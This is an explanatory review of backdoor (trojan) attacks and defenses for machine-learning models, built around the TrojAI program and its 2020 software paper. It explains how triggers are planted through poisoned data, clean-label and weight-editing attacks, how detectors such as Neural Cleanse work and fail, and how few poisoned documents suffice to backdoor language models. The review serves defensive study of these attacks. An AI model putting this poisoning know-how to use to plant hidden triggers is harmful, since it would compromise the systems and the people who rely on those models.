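# TrojAI and the Johns Hopkins APL reviews of backdoor attacks and defenses

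## What Johns Hopkins APL published in 2020, and why

A trojan attack, or backdoor attack, changes a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally until a feature chosen by the attacker, the trigger, appears in its input. The model then responds in a way the attacker also chose. In March 2020 three researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) released open-source software for building such models, so that others could study them and test ways of finding them. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) described the tools, reported a first set of experiments and briefly reviewed the attacks and defenses known at the time. Part of the funding came from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, which runs the TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) program.

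The usual example of a backdoor attack involves traffic signs. A developer trains an image classifier on photographs of signs so that a self-driving car can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. In the version on *TrojAI* (2019), a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. The yellow square distinguishes the mislabeled pictures from the other stop signs, so the model learns to associate it with "speed limit". It still classifies stop signs without a square correctly. Once the car is on the road, anyone who knows what the square does can make the car drive through a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

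An ordinary accuracy test misses this, because the developer's test pictures contain no yellow squares. An attacker therefore wants a trigger that is rare in normal use, and preferably one they can produce at will. The trigger can be a natural part of the scene. IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, a description of the program, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has trained to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Object detectors can also be attacked. TrojAI's *Introduction*, which opens the software's documentation, describes one that mistakes a person for a teddy bear when a target pattern appears on them.

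Karra and colleagues distinguish the trigger from the trojan, two terms that people often confuse. The trigger is the feature of the input, here the yellow square, and the trojan is the hidden behavior the attacker wants it to cause, here reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Two measurements show whether an attack has worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs both to be high, because a model that calls every sign a speed limit sign has a perfect attack success rate, but no buyer would accept it. The APL software also reports accuracy on clean examples of the attacked class alone (unmarked stop signs, in this case), since an average over dozens of sign types could hide a drop in one.

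"Data poisoning" is a less settled term that generally means tampering with training data. Karra and colleagues use it mostly for attacks meant to worsen a model's overall performance, and treat trojans as something more specific. But tampering with data is also the most common way to plant a trojan, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses the term in that sense. An attacker can also alter the weights directly, or add correctly labeled training examples that still produce the trojan (a clean-label attack). Model poisoning means tampering with the training procedure, so that the victim receives a compromised model rather than just compromised data.

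### How trojans differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, so it looks a lot like a triggered input. But the attacker makes an adversarial example after training, by searching for a change to the input that changes the answer of a model nobody has tampered with. Planting a trojan requires the attacker to tamper with the model beforehand to create the weakness.

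An inspector who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether it has been trojaned. If pasting a small patch onto pictures of stop signs makes the model label them "speed limit", the patch may be a trigger that somebody trained in, or it may be an adversarial patch that happens to fool a clean model. Similarly, a model that consistently gets one category wrong could be trojaned or just badly trained. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout the program.

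The people who built the test models made them as accurate as they could, and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, so that a strong reaction to a patch would more probably mean a trojan. This helped, but the research teams still had to write filters to discard false alarms, many of which were ordinary misclassifications. Some attackers also use adversarial perturbations as triggers, which makes trojans even harder to distinguish from natural weaknesses by a model's behavior. The difference lies in how the weakness got into the model, and the inspector doesn't have that history.

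### A software paper with a short review in it

Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley posted *The TrojAI Software Framework* on the preprint server arXiv in March 2020. Some readers will look for a full survey of backdoor attacks by these three, and this is the paper they want, but it is a software paper that reviews the field only in part of its introduction and has 21 entries in its bibliography. The publication list in the program's final report includes the software paper and no survey by the three, though Reese and colleagues warn that the list is not exhaustive. That November, Taylor Kulp-McDowall, who worked on TrojAI at IARPA, recommended *Backdoor Learning: A Survey* by Yiming Li and colleagues to the program's mailing list (Kulp-McDowall, 2020, *New Survey Paper on ML Backdoor Attacks*).

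The short review makes the case for the software. Researchers had published many demonstrations of trojan attacks by 2020, but it was unclear how far any of them generalized. A result with one trigger might not hold for another trigger, or for text instead of images, and a detector that caught one kind of trojan might miss another. Results were also hard to replicate, because there was no standard way to alter the data or train the models. Karra and colleagues list basic questions that nobody had answered: how little of the training data an attacker needs to alter, how to implant a trojan most quickly, and where in an image to put the trigger.

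Their software lets a researcher study such questions by varying one setting at a time. A module called datagen builds the altered data set. For the traffic-sign case, the user would start with components such as the outline of a sign and a sticky note, transform them (by rotation, resizing or a color filter) and merge them at a fixed or random position. The user then defines an experiment in three tables, for the training data, the clean test data and the triggered test data. Each row identifies one file and records its true label, the label used in training and whether it contains the trigger. A second module, modelgen, uses those tables to train as many models as the user requests, on one machine or a cluster. Together, the data set, the experiment definition and the resulting models specify exactly how a batch of models was produced, so another laboratory can repeat the run.

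The first release handled images and text, with a separate branch for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and collecting rewards. Karra and colleagues used the release to train 2,160 small image classifiers for their experiments.

Measuring how well a detector works requires mass-producing models this way, because the tester needs many models, some clean and some trojaned, and must know for certain which are which. Models downloaded from the internet don't come with that information.

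### The program behind it

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, announced TrojAI to potential contractors in February 2019, called for proposals that May and started the work in 2020. The first goal was to detect whether a given model contains a trojan. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, the agency planned a two-year program and then expanded it. A second phase, starting in 2022, extended detection to more kinds of models and added mitigation, which means removing or weakening a trojan while keeping the model useful.

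IARPA had test and evaluation teams hide the trojans and four separate research teams, which the program calls performers, write the detectors. The performer teams were named after ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, and much of their work came from universities such as Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and UC San Diego. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes TrojAI as a collaboration of NIST, IARPA and APL. The final report also credits testers from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. APL was therefore one of the testers, which partly explains why its 2020 paper is about making trojaned models. Ashcraft and Fendley were still on the APL test team when the final report came out.

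NIST ran the examinations in rounds. In each round, the testers released a set of models labeled to show which ones had backdoors, so teams could develop their detectors, and kept other sets secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the secret models in a virtual machine with no network access, then posted the score on a public leaderboard that outside groups could also enter. The testers kept these models secret so that researchers couldn't study them by hand, because IARPA wanted detectors that work without an expert operating them.

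TrojAI's first round used 1,200 image classifiers: 1,000 for development, 100 for testing and 100 held out until the end. For each model, a detector had to give the probability that it contained a trojan. To pass, the detector needed a cross-entropy loss below 0.3465. This measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that always answers 50 percent has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, so the pass mark was half the loss of a detector with no information. On August 3, 2020, TrojAI announced in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that several submissions had passed. The leading one, from the team IceTorch, had a loss of 0.225 and an ROC-AUC of 0.97 on the held-out models. An ROC-AUC of 0.97 means that the detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 97 percent of the time.

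The program started well on a narrow problem. The testers later expanded to language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection. They added large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Over the whole program, they produced 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with trojans. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

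### Why TrojAI inspected finished models

Karra and colleagues thought that keeping attackers away from the training data, or checking the data before using it, was an impractical defense against trojans for much of modern machine learning. Developers gather training sets of around a billion items from the public, and nobody can clean or monitor that much material. Many developers also use transfer learning, in which they adapt a model that someone else has published to a new task, and a trojan in the original model can survive the adaptation.

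Many users do no training themselves. They get a model from a vendor or an open repository, and the supplier may be malicious, careless or itself the victim of an attack. Someone could also alter the model on the supplier's servers or on its way to the customer. This last possibility has gained some support since 2020. Reese and colleagues cite researchers at the security company Wiz, who found weaknesses at Hugging Face, a large host of AI models, that gave them unauthorized access to private models.

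IARPA designed TrojAI for a buyer who receives a complete model, has little or no view of the data and procedure that produced it, and has to decide whether to use it. This buyer can only examine the model itself. One way is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. Another is trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that would set off a trojan if there were one. Methods for finding poisoned items in a training set may work well, but they were mostly outside the program's scope because this buyer has no training set to apply them to.

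Large models are expensive, so discarding one because a detector flags it as suspicious is often impractical, which is largely why IARPA later took up mitigation. According to Reese and colleagues, mitigation always reduces a model's performance on clean inputs, so treating a model that was never trojaned makes it worse with no benefit. Mitigation also doesn't guarantee that a trojan is entirely gone.

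The assumption of an outside supplier fits a lot of real procurement, but an organization that trains its own model under tight control can still end up with a trojaned model if some of its data comes from the web. Large image collections, for example, are often lists of web addresses that point to images on many different servers. When one of those domains expires, an attacker can buy it and serve altered images to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

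As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in use outside the laboratory. When researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. I would expect such a scan to reveal a large campaign of crude trojans, but it might miss a few well-hidden ones because the detectors are imperfect.

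## How the 2020 paper sorted attacks, triggers and defenses

Karra and colleagues sort trojan attacks by what the attacker changes: the training data and its labels, the training data with its labels left correct, or the model. They describe this scheme in one sentence of their introduction and cite one earlier work for each route.

For data with changed labels, that work is BadNets, published in 2017 by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who put a yellow sticker on a stop sign, as in the earlier example. The attacker in BadNets also trained the model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that Chen and colleagues, also in 2017, succeeded without access to the training and with far fewer poisoned pictures.

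Anyone who looks at those pictures can see that the labels are wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2018), whom Karra and colleagues cite for clean-label attacks, avoided this by altering only pictures that already belonged to the attacker's target class. They distorted the pictures to make the ordinary content harder to learn from, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger. However, the attacker needs to know more. According to Goldblum and colleagues, clean-label attacks work best when the attacker has a model built much like the victim's.

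The 2020 paper cites PoTrojan (2018), by Zou and colleagues, as its example of changing the model directly. PoTrojan works at the level of neurons. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes a later attack that flipped only 84 of the 88 million bits in a model and reached an attack success rate of up to 92 percent. A buyer could not have detected this attack by checking the training examples, because it changed the model and not the data.

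The APL software doesn't cover this route, because neither of its modules edits the weights of a finished model.

### What makes a useful trigger

A useful trigger is rare in normal use and under the attacker's control, though the second requirement is not strict. TrojAI's documentation also allows for a trigger that occurs naturally, provided it is present only when the attacker knows what they want the model to do. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, go further and describe a "passive" attack, in which the attacker does nothing after planting the trojan. Their example is a self-driving car that ignores pedestrians in red hats, which endangers anyone who happens to wear one. An attacker with a particular target needs control over the trigger, but one who just wants to cause harm may not.

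The 2020 paper covers four types of trigger:

- **A local pattern** occupies a small part of a picture. The software comes with a flipped Greek lambda, a solid rectangle and a block of random pixels that looks like a QR code. It can place them at the same spot in every picture or at a different spot each time. Researchers can also use the shapes as decoys.
- **A whole-image filter** changes the look of the entire picture. The software has four Instagram filters for this, and Karra and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2019) with first showing that such filters can act as triggers.
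- **An inserted sentence** does the same job in text, following work by Dai, Chen and Li (2019). In the software's example, a sentence added to a positive film review makes the model rate the review as negative.
- **A shift in a game agent's observations** is the paper's own contribution. The agent plays an Atari boxing game and receives numbers from the game's memory, such as the scores and the players' positions, instead of a picture. The trigger adds 100 to each number and wraps around at 256, so 30 becomes 130 and 200 becomes 44. Whenever the trigger is on during training, the reward changes sign, and the agent learns to lose.

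Karra and colleagues don't discuss whether a person could notice the trigger, a distinction that later became a standard way to sort attacks. Wang and colleagues divide data-poisoning attacks into visible and invisible ones, and report that less perceptible triggers usually have lower success rates.

They also don't separate triggers that work on every class from triggers meant for only some. This matters because Gao and colleagues counted most defenses of the time as failing against large triggers, class-specific triggers or both. A filter is about as large as a trigger can be. The trojan in the APL experiments with handwritten digits is class-specific by design. Only pictures of a 4 carry the trigger in training, and the model learns to classify 4s with the trigger as 5s.

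### Three ways to prevent a trojan

Karra and colleagues list three defenses. A developer can secure the training data against tampering, remove bad examples from it, or protect the finished model from later changes. They consider the first two impractical for the huge public data sets described earlier. Protecting the finished model helps only if the model was clean to begin with, and a buyer doesn't know whether it was.

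The case against cleaning is weaker than they suggest, because nobody has to read a billion items by hand. Goldblum and colleagues review several automatic methods, some published before 2020, that examine how a trained model represents each example internally and flag examples that differ from others with the same label. However, Tan and Shokri (2019) showed that an attacker who controls the training can make poisoned examples look ordinary on this test. Goldblum and colleagues list as an open question whether an attacker without that control could do the same. I'd therefore trust these methods more when a developer trains the model in-house than when a customer is given both the model and its data.

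The paper also argues that trojans can survive transfer learning, which is true if the developer retrains only the last layer of the borrowed model. But Goldblum and colleagues report that an ordinary trojan virtually disappears when the developer retrains the whole model on clean data. Researchers had designed sturdier trojans by then, but these also failed unless the developer left most of the layers unchanged.

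### How Neural Cleanse infers a trojan

Karra and colleagues test only one detector, Neural Cleanse (2019), and do not explain it. Neural Cleanse is a form of trigger inversion, and it relies on a trojan giving the model a shortcut to one particular answer.

The inspector needs the model's weights and some clean pictures, but none of the training data. Suppose the model reads handwritten digits. The inspector picks one answer, say 0, and looks for the smallest change that, when applied to pictures of other digits, makes the model answer 0. The search uses gradient descent. The program uses the weights to calculate which pixel changes would push the model toward 0, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change small. The inspector then does the same for each of the other digits, which gives ten changes in all.

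The last step is to compare the sizes of these changes. In a clean model, turning every other digit into a 0 should take a fairly large change, and the other answers should take changes of about the same size. If somebody has trained the model to answer 5 whenever a small patch is present, adding that patch is enough to get a 5. Some answer will always have the smallest change, so the inspector looks for a change that is far smaller than the rest. The answer it produces is the suspected target of the trojan, and the change itself is a rough reconstruction of the trigger.

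The method can raise false alarms, because a patch can fool a clean model too. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor if it works on almost any input. They point out that an attacker can choose a trigger freely, whereas the form of a ghost patch depends on the model. They also note that real triggers usually succeed more often. These differences help an inspector judge a suspicious patch but don't prove whether it is a real trigger.

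Neural Cleanse can also miss trojans. It looks for one small change that works across many pictures, but an image filter isn't a small change, and a trigger meant for a single class may not work across many pictures. Karra and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged only about 18 percent of their trojaned digit models, possibly in part because they put the trigger only on 4s.

### Almost nothing on mitigation

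Karra and colleagues say their software can support research on mitigation, but they don't describe or test any mitigation methods. They cite Fine-Pruning (2018), a well-known mitigation method, but as one of two papers on planting trojans that evade detection.

Goldblum and colleagues explain that Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a trojan may be using them, and then trains the model a little more on clean data. Pruning alone reduces accuracy too much. The combination works better, although accuracy can still drop sharply if the developer has little clean data. Neural Cleanse also includes a repair step, in which the developer adds the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and trains the model to ignore the trigger. The APL team used only the detection half of Neural Cleanse.

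### Compared with two surveys of 2020

Gao and colleagues posted their survey in July 2020, four months after the APL paper. It cites more than 170 works, while the APL paper cites 21. The survey by Goldblum and colleagues also dates from 2020, and a later revision covers work from 2021.

| | Karra and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Goldblum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Software for making trojaned models | Backdoor attacks and defenses | All tampering with training data, including backdoors |
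| Classes of backdoor attack | Changed data and labels; changed model; changed data with correct labels | Code poisoning; outsourced training; pretrained models; data collection; collaborative learning; post-deployment | Basic; pretrained models; clean-label; transfer learning; federated learning |
| Classes of defense | Secure the data; clean the data; protect the model | Blind removal; offline inspection; online inspection; removal after detection | Find poisoned data; find poisoned models; repair models; prevent poisoning in training; federated learning |

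Gao and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of development at which the attacker intervenes, which is more useful to a potential victim than the 2020 APL scheme. The APL scheme puts attacks that use the same mislabeled pictures in one class, whether the pictures came from a contractor hired to train the model or from a stranger who put them on the web. But a developer who collected the pictures can inspect them, while a customer of the contractor may never see them.

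Sorting by stage also reveals attacks that Karra and colleagues leave out. One is code poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a software library that developers use for training. Gao and colleagues think this attack requires the least from the attacker, who needs no access to the data or the model, and could reach the most victims. Another arises in collaborative or federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and any of them may be malicious.

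Goldblum and colleagues' backdoor classes are closer to the APL scheme. The first three roughly match APL's three routes, and the survey adds transfer learning and federated learning. But the survey is much broader because it also covers attacks without a trigger, such as a spammer filling junk mail with words from legitimate email so that a spam filter trained on it starts blocking real messages.

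The gap is larger for defenses. The APL paper's three defenses are all precautions, while most of those in the surveys are for people who may already have a trojaned model. Online inspection, for example, checks inputs as they arrive. A 2019 method called STRIP does this by blending each incoming picture with several others. If the model's answer hardly changes, a trigger is probably causing it. STRIP was available before the APL paper came out, so its omission has more to do with the review's short length than its date. Gao and colleagues also suggest buying models from several unconnected suppliers and accepting only the majority answer, since two attackers are unlikely to choose the same trigger.

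### How later work cites the paper

The later surveys checked here don't cite the 2020 paper as an earlier review, as they probably would if it had served as an overview of the field. Gao and colleagues cite it in a passage on releasing code, as one of two efforts to collect different works into a toolbox, along with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They list two other papers as earlier reviews of backdoor attacks.

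Goldblum and colleagues don't cite the 2020 paper. They refer readers interested in backdoors to Gao and colleagues and to *Backdoor Learning*, the survey that Kulp-McDowall recommended to the TrojAI mailing list. Wang and colleagues don't cite the 2020 paper either, and name *Backdoor Learning* and *A Survey on Neural Trojans* as the earlier reviews. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, by Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), also omits it from its references.

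*TrojanZoo* (2020) presents a rival platform for testing attacks and defenses. Its bibliography lists the TrojAI software's website next to IBM's toolbox.

This is a small sample, but it points toward software. It is weak evidence of whether researchers used the paper as a source of trojaned models, because surveys don't train or test models. Papers that evaluate detectors would be better evidence. Even their citations might understate the software's influence, since anyone who wanted ready-made models could download the labeled sets that the testers released with each TrojAI round.

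## What the 2020 experiments found

Karra and colleagues ran their own experiments because published results were hard to replicate and might not hold for other triggers. They trained many models that differed only in a few known settings, then checked which settings made a trojan easier to embed or to detect.

### 2,160 digit classifiers

The models were small classifiers that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of tiny gray pictures. In each training set, some of the 4s carried a trigger and the label 5. Karra and colleagues varied five settings:

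- **Poisoning level:** 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent.
- **Trigger:** the flipped lambda or the block of random pixels.
- **Placement:** the same spot in every picture, or a spot that varied.
- **Rotation:** the trigger upright or rotated.
- **Batch size**, the number of pictures the model processes between updates to its weights: 16, 32 or 64.

That makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 combinations, or 2,160 models at 15 per combination. The poisoning levels are presumably shares of the 4s, since only about a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures are 4s. If so, the lowest level is about 300 altered pictures.

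Karra and colleagues kept only the models that passed a 95 percent accuracy threshold, and called their number the yield. Triggers in a fixed spot embedded much more reliably than triggers that moved. With the lambda trigger, about 97 percent of the fixed-trigger models passed, compared with about half of the moving-trigger models. Rotating the trigger did not clearly change the yield.

The paper's tables give the yield and the detections together, as a fraction. An entry of 3/14 means that 14 of the 15 models passed and that the detector, Neural Cleanse, flagged three of those 14. This is the row for an upright lambda in varying positions, with a batch size of 16:

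| Poisoning level | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that passed, out of 15 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Passing models flagged by Neural Cleanse | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Poisoning more of the training data made the attack less likely to produce a usable model. One plausible reason is that a moving trigger is harder to learn. If half of the 4s are labeled 5 and the model can't reliably detect the trigger, it will also misclassify 4s without the trigger. With the trigger in a fixed position and the other settings unchanged, at least 11 of the 15 models passed at each poisoning level.

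The detection rates need careful interpretation because the samples can be very small. At 40 percent poisoning, Neural Cleanse caught one of only two passing models.

The paper describes the threshold in two ways. In the notes under the tables, a model needed 95 percent on both clean and triggered data, so the yield would be a count of successful attacks. The main text gives the threshold as 95 percent "on the clean data with and without triggers", so it is unclear whether a model had to classify 95 percent of 4s with triggers as 5s.

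Models trained with a batch size of 16 needed an average of 14.1 passes through the data, while those with a batch size of 64 needed 17.9. Their accuracy on triggered pictures was similar. Karra and colleagues conclude that smaller batches train faster, but the models with a batch size of 16 made about three times as many weight updates in total because smaller batches mean more updates per pass.

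### Why Neural Cleanse caught so few

Neural Cleanse flagged an average of 20.59 percent of the models with the lambda trigger and 13.16 percent of those with the random block trigger. It did better when the trigger stayed in one place (19.61 percent) than when it moved (14.13 percent). The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of about 18 percent, but the averages in its results section come to just under 17 percent.

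The detector had done far better in its developers' tests. *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 paper that introduced it, reports that it flagged all six trojaned models, including one trained on MNIST, and none of the matching clean ones. But the developers used a different kind of attack, with a trigger meant to make the model give one chosen answer whatever the picture showed. The detector searches for a change that does this to more than 99 percent of clean pictures, while the APL trigger only had to work on 4s. Poorly chosen settings can also make Neural Cleanse perform badly.

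All 2,160 models had poisoned training data, so Karra and colleagues could not measure how often Neural Cleanse raises a false alarm on clean models. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Neural Cleanse flags an answer if the change needed to produce it is more than about two standard deviations smaller than the median. If the ten changes in a clean digit model varied in size like independent draws from a bell curve, each would have about a 2.3 percent chance of being that small. By this rough calculation, around one clean model in five would have at least one flagged answer. Real models may not behave this way, but the APL results are compatible with a detector that did no better than chance on these trojans. The TrojAI program's later test sets included clean models, which make it possible to measure false alarms. Clean models made up half of the first round's held-out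 set, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020).

The experiment also supports only limited conclusions because it covers one network design, one collection of very simple pictures and one pair of digits. The comparison between fixed and moving triggers is the best-supported result because it holds across many settings, but it might not carry over to large photographs or text.

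### The boxing agent and the 2021 follow-up

In the paper's other experiment, Karra and colleagues trained the boxing agent to lose when the trigger was on. It trained on ten copies of the game at once, eight normal and two with the trigger. They would consider the trojan successful if the agent averaged at least 50 points of reward in normal games and less than -50 in triggered ones. The agent met both thresholds after about 21.5 million frames of play. In a final test of 100 games of each kind, it averaged 52.22 without the trigger and -62.69 with it.

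The attack can work on a game-playing agent, but one agent is too few to tell how reliably it works. The trigger was also artificial, and a defender might notice game readings that never occur in normal play.

Two of the three APL researchers, Ashcraft and Karra, then looked for triggers without this weakness. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) distinguishes simple triggers, which the normal environment can't produce, from in-distribution triggers, which it can.

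The main example is a grid game called LavaWorld, in which an agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava crosses the grid, which also has a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger is present when the line and the river form a cross or a T. When the trigger was present during training, the agent got a reward only for entering one of the lava squares in that pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 games without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 games with it. The pattern is an ordinary arrangement of the game's own pieces, so nobody has to alter what the agent sees.

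In a second game, Pursuit, four agents work together to surround a fleeing one. Ashcraft and Karra retrained a clean agent, rewarding it for getting within one step of a capture and penalizing it for completing one. The rewards suggested that it learned to stay just short of a capture, but Ashcraft and Karra give no success rates like those for LavaWorld.

They also repeated the boxing experiment with two new simple triggers. One multiplied the numbers from the game's memory by ten, with a wraparound, and the other grayed out a corner of the screen for an agent that played from images. Both agents averaged 52 in normal games, but scored -66 and -60 with their triggers. This makes it seem less likely that the 2020 result was due to chance.

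Ashcraft and Karra expect in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect, since many detectors look for anomalies. That is plausible, but they didn't run any detectors on their agents.

### How little poisoned data is enough

One open question in the 2020 paper was how little of the training data an attacker needs to alter. The digit experiment couldn't establish a minimum because even the lowest poisoning level, 5 percent, was nearly always enough. At that level, 174 of the 180 models with the lambda passed the threshold.

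The question is also based on the assumption that the share of poisoned data is what matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase.

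The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller data set. In these experiments, the trojan made the model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack success rate.

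However, 250 isn't a universal minimum. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the trojan would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though they found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a similar trojan. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that such backdoors can survive clean later training and were stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. The effect was much weaker in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents.

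Other fine-tuning experiments differ on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. In *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number decided whether the model learned the trojan. It never did with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies a different poisoning attack, the share mattered. There, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

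Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this on MNIST, among other cases, in *Homeopathic Learning*. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. The training set also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s after training, the model classified only 9.8 percent of them as 7s. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

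Their explanation is that, without the added pictures, the model can learn to predict 7 from the shapes of the digits without using the patch. The clean pictures show similar shapes that aren't labeled 7. The APL training sets had this kind of contrast at every poisoning level, because at least half of the 4s were unmarked. Clarke and colleagues still found that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is.

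The strength of the trigger matters too. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyzed a very simple model, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. They worked out how the trigger strength an attacker needs, α, depends on π, the share of poisoned data in the class under attack. Here, strength means how far the trigger shifts the input. If the model can only reweight features it already has, α must grow in proportion to π^(-1/2). If it can learn new features, as modern networks do, α only has to grow as π^(-1/4). An attacker who cuts π by a factor of 100 therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only about three times as strong in the second.

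Weaker triggers were also enough for networks trained on MNIST and two other datasets of small images when the networks could learn features. The theory makes the result of Souly and colleagues less surprising but doesn't fully explain it, because under the formula, a fixed number of poisoned examples would still need a trigger about twice as strong when there is 20 times as much clean data.

### Whether defenses now face standard tests

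The 2020 paper also reported that results were hard to compare and replicate, which is still true of much of the research on defenses. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 80 percent provide source code, which lets other groups try to replicate the results. But the papers use different attacks, poisoning levels and measurements, so their results are hard to compare.

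Many of the tests are also easy. About 73 percent of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, another set of small images, while only around 20 percent were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories. About 58 percent of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it. Most papers don't discuss what the defense does to a model with no trojan, the same gap as in the APL experiment.

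To see how much the choice of test matters, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers. On MNIST, the best defenses blocked most attacks and kept accuracy above 90 percent. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defense they compared that kept the model useful while cutting the attack success rate to almost zero. The others failed to stop the attack, ruined the model's accuracy or didn't finish running. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, so some could probably do better with tuning.

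The 2020 experiments tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors separately on ten poisoned models. Results varied with the setup. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful attacks that used Narcissus, a clean-label method.

TrojAI gave detectors a common test on secret models, but most published defenses were never evaluated on it. Abad and colleagues want researchers to agree on a standard protocol and maintain a public list of baseline results, so that each group doesn't have to rerun everyone else's defenses. Their comparison took more than 170 days of computing time.

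## How the reviews of 2025 and 2026 changed the classification

Large language models made the 2020 scheme harder to apply. An image classifier chooses from a list of labels, so an attacker only has to swap one label for another. A chatbot can misbehave in many more ways, and its training data may have no labels to change. In June 2025 six APL researchers published a new scheme for these models in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025). They argue that researchers had borrowed terms from work on image classifiers and were using them inconsistently. "Stealthiness", for example, could mean that poisoned examples were hard to detect or just that there were few of them.

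Neil Fendley is the only one of the review's six authors who also worked on the 2020 paper, which the review doesn't cite. The acknowledgment lists IARPA as a sponsor but doesn't mention TrojAI. The money may well have come through TrojAI, because five of the six authors are on the APL test team listed in the program's final report.

### How the 2025 review sorted 65 papers

For their systematic review, Fendley and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for work in computer science and linguistics since 2018. The title or abstract had to contain a word about attacks (such as "backdoor" or "trigger"), a word about language models (such as "GPT") and a word about training (such as "pretrain"). They screened the results by title and abstract, then by full text. They kept papers on attacks that change a model through its training, and excluded those on jailbreaks,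 other attacks on finished models, and attacks on the systems built around a model. This left 65 papers. They don't report how many the search initially found, so readers can't judge how strict the selection was.

They describe each attack by four choices the attacker makes, which they call specifications:

- the poison set, meaning which examples to use for the attack
- the trigger function, meaning how to change those examples
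- the poison behavior, meaning how the model's output should change
- the deployment, meaning whether the victim gets poisoned data or a poisoned model, and whether the attacker needs to alter inputs at all

Six metrics then describe how well the attack works. They are attack success rate, clean performance, efficiency (how much the attack achieves for the amount of data poisoned), persistence (whether it survives further training, defenses or a change of task), clean labels, and the stealthiness of the poisoned inputs or model. The formula for attack success rate (ASR) is:

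ASR = (1/N) × Σ F(y, M(x))

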